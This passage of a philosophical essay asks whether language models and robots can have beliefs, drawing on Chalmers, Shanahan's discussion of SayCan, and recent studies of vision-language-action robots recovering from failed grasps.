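Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought, and doesn't argue that language models think. He also says that a pure thinker, which has no senses, couldn't fully grasp what red is, or perceive a dog and think "that is plaster". If it can observe its own thoughts, it could think about "the thing that is causing this thought", but it would be picking that thing out by description rather than seeing it.

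Language would make up for some of this. A being that could receive and produce text could come to think about Barack Obama by reading about him, as most of us did. If a speaker told it "That person is hungry", it could then discuss "that person", but it would be relying on the speaker's view of him.

For vision-language models, these limits matter more than the possibility of pure thinkers. The argument may help defend the idea that a model could believe there are infinitely many primes, but "That dog is made of plaster" expresses a kind of belief that a pure thinker couldn't have. A model given a photograph of the dog isn't a pure thinker on Chalmers's definition, because for his argument he counts any input from the outside world as sensing. It is a separate question whether the photograph lets the model think of the dog as "that", the way seeing the dog lets us.

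Training on pictures seems to add little to a model's general knowledge of how things look and feel. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,400 questions without pictures, such as whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 per cent correctly, compared with 86 per cent for people. Four vision-language models scored on average 2.3 points higher than the text-only models they were built from.

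All these models are now old, but Chalmers would expect a small difference, because text already contains much of this information. However, a model could not learn from any amount of text whether the dog in somebody's garden moved this morning.

### A robot looking for a sponge

A robot in the garden could find out. Shanahan considered whether a body would make the difference, using the example of SayCan, a system from 2022 that connected a language model to a physical robot. A user could ask it, for instance, to clear up a spill, and it chose from a list of simple actions. The language model estimated how useful each action would be, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate whether the robot could carry it out at that moment. SayCan then multiplied the two estimates:

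score = usefulness × feasibility

Suppose, with invented figures, that the language model gives "find a sponge" 0.6 and "find a towel" 0.3. There is no sponge in sight, so the sensor module gives the same actions 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the figures for each action gives 0.06 for the sponge and 0.27 for the towel, so the robot looks for a towel. The language model's estimates don't depend on what is in the room, so a robot using them alone would have looked for a sponge.

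Shanahan accepts that the words in SayCan were arguably grounded, since they linked perception to action. But he thinks we should be just as cautious about such robots as about chatbots. The language model had learned from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them. The system also did little with language beyond taking instructions and describing its actions. If a robot said "I can get you a cup" and then fetched one, a user might naturally say it knew there was a cup nearby, but an engineer might hesitate to say it really understood the situation, especially if it could perform only a handful of actions in a carefully controlled room.

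### After a missed grasp

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of dividing the work this way. The model turns camera pictures and an instruction into the robot's movements. *Recova* (2026) reports that robots with such models have folded laundry, assembled boxes and cleaned unfamiliar homes. The camera keeps supplying new pictures, so when a robot fails to pick up a bowl, the model may soon have evidence that the gripper is empty.

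It doesn't always use this evidence. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the path to the plate anyway. In another case, the robot failed to open a drawer as instructed but went on to make placing movements near a plate. *Recova* suggests this likely happens because most training recordings show successful attempts, so they give the model little guidance on what to do after a failure.

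*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often models controlling a physical robot arm recovered without help in tasks such as sorting objects by colour. π0.5 recovered in 30.8 per cent of its opportunities, Wall-X in 20.5 per cent, ACT in 6.5 per cent and SmolVLA in 3.2 per cent. The samples were small. ACT, for example, recovered twice in 31 opportunities.

A robot could also recover without noticing that anything had gone wrong if it repeated a movement and happened to succeed the second time. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which examines general-purpose AI agents that control robots directly, analyses 12,163 failed actions from 1,989 attempts at tasks. After each failure, it looks for the first later action that shows a verified recovery. Such a recovery shows that the robot corrected the problem, but only further tests could show that the agent had recognised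 it.

A separate vision-language model can help recognise failures. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), one such model correctly identified what had gone wrong in 86.8 per cent of 38 cases where a drinks can had either fallen over on the table or dropped to the ground. It did so in 79.5 per cent of 39 cases where a robot organising a toolbox had failed in one of three ways. The model chose only among the possible failures for each task, so guessing would have been right about half the time for the can and a third of the time for the toolbox. All the cases were failures, so these figures don't show how often the model would report a failure when nothing was wrong.

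*Recova* describes a more complete system. An AI agent monitors the task, starts a recovery when something goes wrong, checks that the robot can continue, and resumes the task. If no existing recovery is suitable, a person demonstrates one, which the robot can reuse after similar failures. This resembles the system Shanahan imagined, which checks its claims and keeps the corrections. But the robot keeps skills, such as how to deal with a dropped object. We would also want to know whether it can keep a fact, for example that somebody has glued the black bowl to the table, and tell the next person who asks for the bowl.

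### Learning words by doing things together

These robots meet some of Shanahan's conditions. They operate among the same solid objects as people, get new evidence through their cameras, and in some cases change what they do when an action fails. The role of language in their behaviour is less certain.

Xie and Alanwar tested what robots do when an instruction conflicts with the scene. When only the instruction identified the task, the robot completed the right task in 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout was enough to identify the task during training. When the researchers swapped the instruction in these scenes, a model of the same design never followed the new one. The more capable π0.5 followed it in 28 per cent of trials and completed neither task in 42 per cent.

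A model can do well in training by responding to the layout alone, as with dogs and kennels that always appear together. A robot controlled by such a model can move competently around a shared room even if nothing a person says affects what it does. If someone said "No, the other bowl", she would not be settling a disagreement with it.

These robots also don't learn language as children do. Their language usually comes from a model trained on text, or text and pictures, before it controlled anything. The model then learns to connect instructions with movements from recordings of robots, but during this training nobody asks what the robot meant or corrects its choice of words. The people who demonstrate recoveries in *Recova* come closer to joint activity, though they are teaching the robot movement rather than language.

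Learning language through joint activity is less clearly a condition for belief, especially since Shanahan himself gives more weight to what a finished model is like than to how it was made. If a robot could discuss with us whether the pot was full, look inside, and accept that it had been wrong, it would be odd to deny that it had beliefs just because it had learned to talk by reading. We can treat joint activity as the way people normally acquire these abilities, and test a robot for the abilities themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to things.

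### Is action part of belief, or evidence of it?

Robots can seem to be better candidates for having beliefs for two reasons. One is that a state that could never affect what its owner does would not be a belief. Davidson accepts something like this, since he thinks it is part of the concept of a belief that it tends to cause certain actions. The other reason is that action is good evidence of belief, as smoke is of fire, even if it isn't part of what belief is.

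The constitutive claim has to be about tendencies to act rather than actual movement, because illness or circumstances can stop a tendency from taking effect. The paralysed woman's belief that the pot is full would lead her to tell the nurse not to fill it, if she could speak. The actions needn't be bodily either. Chalmers thinks it plausible that arithmetical thought must involve mental action, but much less plausible that it must involve the capacity to move.

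In this form, the claim doesn't exclude systems without bodies. When a model tells somebody with a dog allergy to stay out of the garden, it has acted, and a state representing the dog may have helped cause that action. The claim does rule out a state that a probe can read but that affects no answer.

Movement alone also doesn't settle whether a robot has a belief. The robot that carried an empty gripper to the plate may have falsely believed it was holding the bowl, or it may have had no belief about the bowl and merely been completing a familiar sequence of movements. It would have moved the same way in either case. As with the five-legged dog, we would have to look at what else it does. If it had the false belief, it should hold out its gripper when somebody asks for the bowl, and it should go back to the table once it has a clear view of the empty gripper. If it did neither, we would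 have no reason to credit it with a belief.

A robot allows more tests of this kind than a chatbot does, because what it says, where it reaches and which way it points its camera can all be evidence of what it believes. But we can still test a model that only receives photographs. After the model reports that the pot is full, a user can send a picture of the pot lying on its side and ask whether there is enough water for tea.
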